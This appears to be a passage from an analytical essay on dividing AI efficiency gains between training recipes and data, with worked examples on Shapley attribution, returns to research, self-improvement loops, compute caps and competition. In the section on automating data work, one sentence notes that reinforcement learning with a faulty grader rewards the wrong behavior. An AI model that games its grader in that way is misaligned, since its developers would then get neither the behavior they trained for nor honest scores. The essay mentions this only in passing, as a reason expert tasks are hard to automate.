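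Both results can be right. When two changes have additive effects on the score, their compute gains multiply only if every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Suppose the old recipe on the old corpus scores 30 at 10^19 FLOP, and would score 33 at 10^20 and 39 at 10^21. The new recipe and the new corpus each add 3 points on their own, which is worth a factor of 10 in compute. Together they raise the score to 36, so their effects are additive. But the old combination would reach 36 at about 10^20.5 FLOP, so the joint gain is about 32, rather than the 100 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

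Benchmark curves often have this shape at small scale, where models start close to guessing and then improve faster. Near the top of a benchmark, where the curve flattens, the error would reverse, and additive scores would imply a joint gain larger than the product.

The 88 percent figure also overstates how well the additive model fits, because a large difference between corpora can dominate the variance and hide an interaction. Suppose a new recipe alone adds 2 points, a new corpus alone adds 5, and the two together also add 5. The recipe then adds nothing on the new corpus, which is a strong interaction, but an additive model would still explain 94 percent of the variance in the four scores, including the baseline.

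Noise may account for some of the missing factor. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points, a factor of three corresponds to fewer than 3 points, and a one-point error changes a gain by a factor of almost 1.5. Patel and Han ran several seeds, which determine random choices such as the starting weights, to get cleaner bounds. But the grid behind the additive fit has only one run for each combination, so nobody can tell how much of the unexplained 12 percent is noise and how much is interaction. The runs used for the fit also had a smaller budget than those behind the headline gains.

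In the experiment, better corpora raised scores under both old and new recipes, which supports a fairly weak kind of independence but doesn't support multiplying the two gains.

### Gains that overlap and gains that need each other

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a shortfall of similar size among changes to the recipe alone. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured joint gain was 7.9. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the product is 3.55 and the joint gain was 1.33.

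The researchers measured each of those four gains by replacing one component of a modern model with its older version. They compare this to fitting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't suit it. Removing any one modern component therefore appears to reduce efficiency a lot, and multiplying the four measured gains together overstates the total gain.

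This differs from overlap. If two changes have a joint gain of 4 and each has a gain of 3 when added alone to the old model, they overlap, because the second adds only a factor of 1.33 once the first is in place. If instead removing either one from the finished model loses a factor of 3, each change alone has a gain of only 1.33, so the two need each other. In both cases the separate figures multiply to 9. A product that exceeds the joint gain can therefore mean that the changes overlap or that they need each other, depending on whether the researcher added them to the old model or removed them from the finished one. If Patel and Han's separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and corpus, their shortfall points to overlap.

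The shortfall also depends on how the researchers estimate the joint gain. Curves fitted across many model sizes give 1.33, while the training curves of individual models give 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. For the whole move from the LSTM, however, individual training curves increase the shortfall, since they lower the joint gain from 7.9 to 5.9.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five recipe changes together in small models trained on 300 million tokens of FineWeb. Each change could be on or off, which gives 32 combinations. Sengupta trained models with a balanced half of these combinations, using two seeds for each, and measured their loss.

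The larger gains mostly added up. Muon, a recent optimizer, lowered the loss by 0.051 on average, and replacing most of the attention layers with a kind of memory that needs less compute lowered it by 0.037. But Muon's gain was smaller with the new layers, about 0.038 compared with 0.063 without them, assuming three-way interactions are negligible. This assumption can't be confirmed because only half the possible combinations were tested. A gate on the attention layers lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline, but raised it very slightly on average across the tested combinations.

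The repeated runs made such small effects credible. A standard statistical method, applied to the first set of runs, estimated the variation between identical runs at about 0.020. The repeats showed that it was 0.0036, small enough for several interactions to be distinguished from it. Patel and Han's grid would need repeated runs too. Sengupta's results don't directly show the effect of data, though, because every model used the same corpus.

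In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that data and recipe interact. They trained 125-million-parameter models on the *DataComp-LM* corpus and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original corpus gave better loss and benchmark results at one ordinary learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher rate. They suggest that near-duplicate text favors smaller steps.

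Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a fair comparison requires tuning the settings separately for each corpus. In Patel and Han's experiment, the settings are part of the recipe, so a corpus may be paired with settings that don't suit it. This is unlikely to reverse a difference as large as the one between OpenWebText and Ultra-FineWeb, but it could easily change the order of two corpora from neighboring years or create what looks like an interaction.

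*LLMs on the Line* gives some support to the case for independence. It plots curves relating loss on general text to loss on test questions. These curves shift when the corpus changes, but they hardly moved when the researchers switched from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Both architectures seem to learn whatever a corpus teaches that helps with the tests. The curves leave out compute, though, so they can't show whether a better architecture saves the same share of FLOP on every corpus.

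### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, removes the dependence on order. It adds members one at a time, credits each with the resulting gain, and averages each member's credit over all possible orders. The averaged credits sum to the group's total winnings, and members who contribute equally get equal credit.

In the invented example, the recipe contributes a factor of 2 if it comes first and 1.33 if it comes second. Because these are multipliers, the average is taken over their logarithms:

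recipe: √(2 × 1.33) ≈ 1.63

corpus: √(3 × 2) ≈ 2.45

The gains from the recipe and the corpus multiply to the joint gain of 4. On a logarithmic scale, the recipe accounts for 35 percent of the joint gain and the corpus for 65 percent. These shares depend on the unit. Averaging the FLOP saved, instead of the logarithms of the gains, gives 39 percent for the recipe and 61 percent for the corpus.

The same calculation works for Patel and Han, again assuming that their separate gains start from the 2019 pair and that the joint gain is 15. Recipes contribute a factor of 3.7 if they come first but only 15/12 = 1.25 if they come last. Data contributes a factor of 12 if it comes first and about 4.1 if it comes last. The averages are 2.1 for recipes and 7.0 for data, which gives data 72 percent of the joint gain on the logarithmic scale. Data's share is 92 percent when it comes first and 52 percent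 when it comes last, so data contributes more than recipes in either order.

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide progress in image classification among algorithms, compute and the number of training images. This method averages each factor's contribution over the six orders in which the three can be added. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, they credit algorithms with 41.6 percent of the improvement in accuracy, compute with 43.6 percent and images with 14.8 percent. The algorithmic share ranges from about 25 to 71 percent depending on which two models are compared. They repeated the calculation in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to a change in accuracy p when p is near 0 or 1. The shares for AlexNet and ViT-e changed little, to 40.2, 42.6 and 17.2 percent.

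For language models, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to larger models and data sets, and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. The algorithmic share is about 41 percent between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but only 5 percent between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2. In both studies, the researchers did not train the missing combinations, so they averaged the predictions of a fitted equation. Any error in how the equation separates time from scale carries over into the shares.

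### Which items belong to which factor

Shapley values divide a gain among factors that the analyst must choose beforehand. Between the 2012 network and GPT-3, Ho and colleagues credit 18.9 percent of the gain to algorithms, and most of that share comes from using data more efficiently. If better corpora fully explained this efficiency, the algorithmic share would fall to 2.1 percent, even though every number in the calculation would stay the same.

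Patel and Han face this problem with filtering. They count new methods of extracting and filtering text as improvements in data. If only the raw web pages counted as data, much of the factor of 12 could count as algorithmic improvement, and the conclusion in their essay's title might be reversed. Their runs can't show how much, because OpenWebText and Ultra-FineWeb differ in both source pages and filters. To find out, a researcher could apply the newest filter to a 2019 crawl and treat the filter as a third factor.

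Adding a factor to the list can also change the shares of the others, even when the developer's work is the same. Suppose reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives no gain unless the developer has a training method, a set of problems and a program that grades the attempts. If the grader counts as part of the problems, the method and the problems each get half the credit. If the grader is listed separately, each of the three gets a third. Data's total share is then two-thirds if the grader counts as data and one-third if it counts as software.

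### From small runs to large ones

Patel and Han don't claim their result shows that data matters more than recipes in general. They studied only pre-training, and even their biggest runs used tens of millions of times less compute than the largest models do. Most of their corpora come from Common Crawl, and they didn't test synthetic data or material written by experts. Different corpora might also score best on a different set of benchmarks.

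Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less for large models, in line with the results of Mohri and colleagues. They add that developers now train some models on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to make them cheaper to run. With a strict filter, such a model would have to train on the same data dozens of times. The factor of 12 may therefore shrink with scale. However, the newer corpora are also larger, which hardly helps in these small runs but would help more in large ones, and that would tend to raise the factor.

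Another reason the recipes may be undervalued is that, as Patel and Han argue, much of the research on them was mainly meant to make large runs possible at all. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many changes to normalization, starting weights and attention exist to prevent this. That benefit doesn't appear at 10^19 FLOP, where the GPT-2 recipe still works.

At a scale where the old recipe fails, no amount of compute lets it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* allows for this case in its formal definitions. A researcher could divide the gain in benchmark points instead. But a better corpus adds nothing to a run that fails, so a Shapley calculation would give the recipe at least half of the improvement, however good the new corpus was.

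## What each accounting choice implies for forecasts

Forecasters who extrapolate past efficiency gains have to decide what produced them. They can keep a single residual that combines recipes and data, treat data as a separate input, or divide the data gains, counting curation methods as algorithms and purchased or finite material as an input. All three choices can fit the same historical record, but they imply different views of what could speed up or stop progress.

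| Choice | What counts as efficiency | What research effort should include | What can slow the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual | Recipes and all data gains | Recipe research, data teams, data purchases | Slower growth in total effort |
| Data as a separate input | Recipes only | Recipe research only | Slower recipe research, or too little good data |
| Data gains divided | Recipes and curation methods | Recipe research and data teams | Slower research, or a shortage of raw text, expert work or tasks |

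### Data in a model of self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues model how AI could speed up its own development. They start from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the pace of discovery depends on research effort and on how much researchers have already discovered. Past discoveries can speed up research by providing tools, or slow it down because the easy ideas have already been found. Cunningham and colleagues add AI that contributes to research, so better algorithms make AI more capable, which in turn speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

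The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1 percent more efficiency raises capabilities by 2 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.3 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.6. If past discoveries also speed up new ones directly, with an elasticity of 0.2, the total is 0.8. With researchers and compute fixed, progress accelerates only if the total is above 1. At 0.8, the growth rate falls over time unless researchers or compute are added.

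Data enters this model as an input to capabilities, so a shortage would weaken the link between better algorithms and more capable AI. Whether it does depends on the formula. Let A be efficiency, T training compute and D data. If

capabilities = (A × T)^a × D^b,

then 1 percent more efficiency always raises capabilities by a percent, however scarce data becomes. If instead

capabilities = min(A × T, D),

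better algorithms stop helping as soon as A × T exceeds D. A data term is therefore not enough to represent a bottleneck. The modeler also has to decide how far algorithms and compute can substitute for data, and Cunningham and colleagues leave that open.

In an extended version of the model, more capable AI raises a developer's revenue, which pays for more data, which further raises capabilities. If 1 percent more capability brings in 0.5 percent more revenue, and 1 percent more data adds 0.2 percent to capabilities, this loop adds 0.1 toward the threshold of 1. The model assumes that spending turns into data in proportion to output. That is reasonable for labels and tasks, but not for web pages, because their number doesn't double when a company's revenue does. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the research loop, so reclassifying a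 gain from algorithms to data moves it to a slower loop.

### Returns to research

Whether the research loop can sustain itself depends partly on the returns to research, which are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A simple version of the Jones model shows why this ratio is useful. With research effort R,

growth rate of efficiency = R^λ × A^(−β),

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how much harder discoveries become as efficiency rises. For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, growing effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, which means that λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of efficiency. The ratio of the two growth rates is then λ/β, and a researcher can calculate it without measuring λ or β.

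The method requires a roughly steady rate of progress. Ho and colleagues tested for a one-time change at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced one only in 2017, though they warn that their data could easily miss smaller changes.

The accounting choice has a large effect on the result. Suppose research effort grows 2.5-fold a year. The small-scale experiment that paired old and new recipes with old and new corpora gave a joint efficiency gain of 1.57-fold a year and a gain from recipes alone of 1.24-fold. The returns are

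joint: ln 1.57 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.49

recipes only: ln 1.24 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.23.

Each doubling of effort is associated with about half a doubling of efficiency under the joint rate, and with less than a quarter of a doubling if only recipes are counted.

But 0.23 is the return to recipe research only if effort on recipes also grew 2.5-fold a year. If total effort grew that fast mainly because the developer expanded its data team, and recipe effort grew only 1.5-fold, the return to recipe research would be ln 1.24 / ln 1.5, or 0.53. The 0.23 estimate would then be too low because it counts the data team's work as recipe research.

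The gains from recipes and data also overlap, so a model with a separate term for each can double-count. Better data alone gave a 1.51-fold gain a year in the experiment, a return of 0.45. Adding that to the 0.23 for recipes gives 0.68, well above the joint figure of 0.49. The Shapley split from the previous section avoids the double-counting, giving about 0.14 for recipes and 0.35 for data.

### Counting gains and effort together

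The rule for consistent accounts is that if data gains are in the numerator, the spending that produced them belongs in the denominator.

Breaking the rule does not always distort the result, because only growth matters. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of effort as an average over its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. If data spending grows as fast as everything else, leaving it out changes nothing. Suppose instead that data takes 30 percent of the research budget and grows fourfold a year, while the rest grows 2.5-fold. Total effort then grows at

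0.7 × ln 2.5 + 0.3 × ln 4 ≈ 1.06,

or about 2.9-fold a year. The return on the joint gain falls from 0.49 to 0.43. These growth rates should exclude price changes, since paying experts twice as much for the same work does not double the data.

Cunningham and colleagues take their efficiency growth from Ho and colleagues, whose threefold annual rate includes data quality. For effort, they use growth of about threefold a year in researchers and experimental compute, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. Their calibration does not strictly follow the rule, because effort excludes data purchases while efficiency growth includes data quality.

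The omission probably matters little for this rate. Headcounts at AI developers already include the people who build corpora, and experimental compute includes the runs that test filters. Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, for which developers paid almost nothing for most of their text, and they left out distilled models. A mismatch in dates may matter more, because the efficiency rate covers 2012 to 2023 but the staff figures come from 2022 to 2025. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, the true return was higher than 1.

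The rest of the calibration turns the return into a test for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. Acceleration then requires

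return to research × 6.5 × effect of one index point on research effort > 1.

With a return of 1, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when evidence that AI sped up engineering was inconclusive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 percent per point when compounded over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

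The result changes with the efficiency rate, even when effort grows threefold a year in every case.

| Gains counted as efficiency | Annual rate | Return to research | Effect per index point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes only, small-scale experiment | 1.24× | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Recipes and data, same experiment | 1.57× | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2.1 | 0.07 |

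With Epoch AI's best guess, the required effect is below the estimated 0.09, so the same calculation would imply that AI progress has already begun to accelerate by itself. The consistency rule also matters most in this case, because the tenfold rate includes post-training, where developers buy large amounts of labels and tasks. If including those purchases raised the growth of effort from threefold to about 3.7-fold a year, the condition for self-acceleration would no longer hold.

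Epoch AI describes a simpler test, in which progress accelerates if the return is above 1. This assumes that the other two terms multiply to 1. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of the return fall both above and below 1, and suggests that replacing the threefold rate with a tenfold one would raise them several-fold. But the growth-rate formula gives an increase by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and less if the faster progress also took more effort.

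The denominator may also be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues could not include this properly because they didn't know what share of spending it represented.

### Whether better use of data rules out a shortage

Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of good data as a possible bottleneck, but give a reason to doubt it. They read Ho and colleagues as arguing that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", which implies that data will not run short, because a fixed stock of text goes further if models learn more from each token every year.

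That inference holds only if the training recipes improved, and Ho and colleagues' method can't distinguish better recipes from better training text. If the text improved because developers filtered it more strictly, the conclusion can reverse.

Suppose a pool contains 100 trillion tokens and the average token has a value of 1. If a new recipe extracts ten times as much from every token, the pool is worth 1,000 trillion of the old tokens. If a filter instead finds the best tenth of the pool, and those 10 trillion tokens are worth 10 each, together they are worth 100 trillion. Training on them takes far less compute, but the total value of the pool is unchanged.

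If a filter keeps a share k of the pool, and the average kept token is worth q times the average token in the full pool, then unless the discarded text was harmful, k × q cannot exceed 1, so filtering saves compute without adding to the effective stock of data.

This rough projection assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the four- to fivefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and that effective data per token grows 2.5-fold, close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. It also assumes that developers increase model size and effective data in proportion and never repeat text. Training tokens then grow by a factor of √(4.5/2.5), or 1.34, a year. If the whole gain in effective data per token came from filtering, the raw text behind those tokens would have to grow by a factor of at least √(4.5 × 2.5), or 3.35, a year.

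| Source of the gain per token | Training tokens after five years | Raw text needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No gain | 43× | 43× |
| Better recipes | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| Stricter filtering | 4.3× | At least 420× |

The same measured trend can thus mean either that developers need hardly any more text or that they need more than exists. Developers would relax the filter long before they needed 420 times as much text, but effective data would then grow more slowly, which is the bottleneck that the inference was supposed to rule out.

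Other ways of improving data fall between these cases. Adding new expert answers and model-generated exercises can raise average quality without discarding any data. This makes a shortage of web text less important but requires more expert labor or compute.

### Extending the trend

A forecaster who uses one residual usually assumes it will keep growing at its past rate. At the joint rate from the small-scale experiment, efficiency would rise 9.5-fold in five years. If better corpora stopped arriving and recipes kept improving 1.24-fold a year, efficiency would rise only 2.9-fold. That may still be too high, because the recipe gain was smaller on the newest corpus, probably only about 1.25-fold over all six years. At that rate, recipes would add about 20 percent in the next five.

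These figures exaggerate the contrast because data gains are unlikely to stop all at once. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering pre-training text is a one-time boost, while developers may find it easier to expand the supply of post-training data. Forecasters can represent this difference by separating the gains from curation and from purchased tasks. Curation can improve until it ranks the available text about as well as possible, while the supply of purchased tasks can grow as long as budgets do.

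Treating all data as finite would also be a mistake, because developers already make much of their new material themselves. That material is limited by the cost of making another useful task and by how much improvement the task brings. A forecaster who combined reinforcement learning tasks and web text in one data term, capped at the number of web pages, would predict that progress stops when the text runs out.

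The split hardly matters to someone estimating how much compute today's methods would need for a given capability, because they can use the combined gain without knowing where it came from. Epoch AI gives an example in which the total mattered most. Ajeya Cotra's forecast originally put the median date for transformative AI around 2050, and a later critic argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress.

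### Automating data work

Some data gains may not depend on people, so they could be automated rapidly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that many past improvements in pre-training corpora are the kind that automated researchers could find by experiment. They could change a filter, train a small model on the result, measure its performance and try again. *DataComp-LM* found human judgments of quality of little use in choosing text, which also suggests that people may not be essential to this work.

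This supports counting data curation as part of the research loop. A forecasting model that left all data gains out of the loop would omit a possible source of acceleration, even if most past gains came from data.

Current evidence on automated research does not show how far such a search could go. Cunningham and colleagues tested AI agents on speeding up NanoGPT training. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, but its returns fell much more slowly. The NanoGPT contest forbids changes to the stream of training tokens, so the result concerns recipes, and agents might do better or worse at finding good data.

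Tasks that need professional knowledge are harder to automate because grading them takes expert judgment, and reinforcement learning with a faulty grader rewards the wrong behavior. Cunningham and colleagues still think AI could help design future training environments, and developers are only beginning to learn how to build good ones.

If AI speeds up only part of the work, progress may come in a short spurt. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

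1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, total efficiency A is 1. Making the second process 100 times as efficient raises A only to 1.98, because the first still takes as much compute as before. Total efficiency could be limited in the same way if automated researchers greatly improved the curation of existing text, but the remaining problems required expert material whose supply hardly changed.

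The effect would probably differ between subjects. Programs can check answers in mathematics and much of software engineering, so AI systems can produce useful training data there with little human help. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, and allow for a case where AI becomes much better at improving algorithms while data shortages hold back its other practical abilities. A single data term would hide that difference, so a forecaster needs at least two, one for the skills used in AI research and one for the rest of the economy.

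### Acceleration without more training compute

Some forecasts concern whether software could improve rapidly while compute stays fixed. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, warns in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that past rates are a poor guide because much of the measured gain came from using the same algorithms at larger scale. Using projections from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, it compares a 21,400-fold gain along the historical path of compute with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency takes about 7 months to double in the first case and 13 in the second.

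Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula,

capabilities = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T both equal 100, capabilities are 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase capabilities until compute also grows. With the usual formula, A × T, the same change in A would raise capabilities tenfold.

Data gains may be less vulnerable to this bottleneck. Epoch AI suggests that better reinforcement learning environments might be enough to cause rapid acceleration at fixed compute, though it is unsure how far this could go. Data filters seem to support this argument even more strongly, since Mohri and colleagues found that they help less as compute grows. Holding compute fixed preserves their advantage and stops the demand for training tokens from rising.

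But the gain from selection is limited at fixed compute. Suppose developers choose 20 trillion training tokens from a pool of 240 trillion. They keep a twelfth of the pool, so by the earlier argument even perfect selection would make the chosen tokens worth at most about 12 times as much per token as unfiltered text. Developers have already achieved some of that gain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the whole gain would supply about 13 months of progress. This bound is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the rejected text does no harm and that a token's value doesn't depend on the rest of the corpus. New tasks and synthetic data could bring larger gains.

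Past dependence on scale doesn't rule out acceleration at fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. Forethought points out that larger runs may also open up kinds of improvement nobody has yet seen, so the historical pattern could make a later acceleration either less or more likely.

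How much AI progress can accelerate also depends on how much of normal progress comes from slow data work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 percent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Suppose half of normal progress, measured in doublings, comes from data that people must supply and cannot supply any faster. To fit three years of progress into one, the other half would have to run five times as fast, since 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. If the accounting instead treats all of this progress as a single residual that speeds up together, a threefold speedup would be enough.

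The same issue affects proposals to limit AI by capping the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed agreement that would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP. Its designers were concerned that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would achieve what takes 243 times as much compute today. If efficiency at fixed compute doubles only every 13 months, the factor is about 25. That lower figure comes from comparisons on the same corpus, so it leaves out gains from better data. An agreement that restricted research on architectures and optimizers but not the purchase of expert tasks could become less effective faster than the factor of 25 implies.

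### Longer or shorter timelines

Cunningham and colleagues cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that "most algorithmic progress is data progress" as evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. The argument can also support longer timelines. If developers have to pay experts to cover one skill after another, their models may still lack people's general ability to learn. Covering all human work this way could be slow and expensive, and would be unlikely to produce a sudden jump in ability.

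One reply is that the process could transform the economy without resembling human learning. A developer can identify a valuable skill its models lack, build the data and environments to teach it, include them in the next training run, and repeat. Even if this is much less efficient than human learning, it could automate a large share of work within a decade or so.

The cost could also fall for two reasons. Models may learn to apply skills outside the tasks they trained on, so each new occupation would need less training material than the last. AI can also help write the tasks and check the answers.

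How quickly that cost falls may matter more than whether the gain counts as data. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 800 occupations, each costs $500 million to cover, and developers spend $10 billion a year. If the cost stays constant, they cover 20 occupations a year and finish in 40 years. If it halves every year, they cover 20 in the first year, 40 in the second and 80 in the third, and finish during the sixth. Two people could therefore agree that data drives progress and still disagree by decades about when AI could do most jobs.

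A forecast with one residual can't represent this disagreement, because it includes neither the number of skills left to cover nor the cost of covering them. A forecast that treats data as a separate input includes both. Dividing the gains also shows whether better methods of making data could lower that cost.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The accounting choice also affects forecasts about competition, because private data is usually harder to copy than a training method.

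In Fogelson and colleagues' model, every developer gets the same annual gain from algorithms and data. If that gain is threefold and hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, a developer with a fixed budget gets a thousandfold increase in effective compute in about five years. If half of that threefold gain, measured in doublings, comes from private data that the developer cannot obtain, its annual gain from algorithms and data is only √3, or 1.73-fold, and the same increase in effective compute takes about eight and a half years.

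Fogelson and colleagues prove that developers with different growth rates eventually converge on measures with a maximum, such as a percentage score. The proof still holds when part of the leader's gain is private, provided the follower keeps improving, so private gains only delay convergence. Developers may not converge on measures without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete. If performance rises with the logarithm of effective compute, private gains make the gap widen faster every year.

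Data on released models show large differences between developers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used training compute, release period and developer to explain the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. The developer term is a residual: it captures each company's effect on scores that compute and release period don't explain. They say it can include good data sets, teacher models, engineering skill and private training techniques.

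The study estimates that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect accounting, because its phi models use a lot of synthetic data and the study estimates compute as 6ND, which leaves out the models that generated the data. It would be risky for a forecast to attribute the whole factor of 60 to a better recipe that competitors could copy, or to a private corpus they could never match.

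Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. A fixed company advantage, from data or anything else, cannot explain that gap. Some models may have trained on data better suited to the exam, but the study cannot separate this from differences in tuning and specialization.

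Private efficiency seems to matter less among the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. Below the frontier, private techniques and shared progress both help developers reach the same score with much less compute. So private data could give a company a lasting advantage in small, cheap models without securing its lead in the most capable ones.

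Competitors can also gain some of the benefits of a secret corpus without seeing it. When a company sells access to a model, they can train on the model's answers and acquire some of the capabilities it gained from the private data. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. Companies can reduce this leakage by withholding their best models or offering them only to selected customers, but then they give up revenue.

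A competitor that trains on another model's answers still has to build environments and run large-scale reinforcement learning to improve beyond that model. Epoch AI guesses that training on other models' outputs can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably not close it. It doubts that copying algorithms helps the smaller developer much, because the richer company can also use the smaller one's discoveries.
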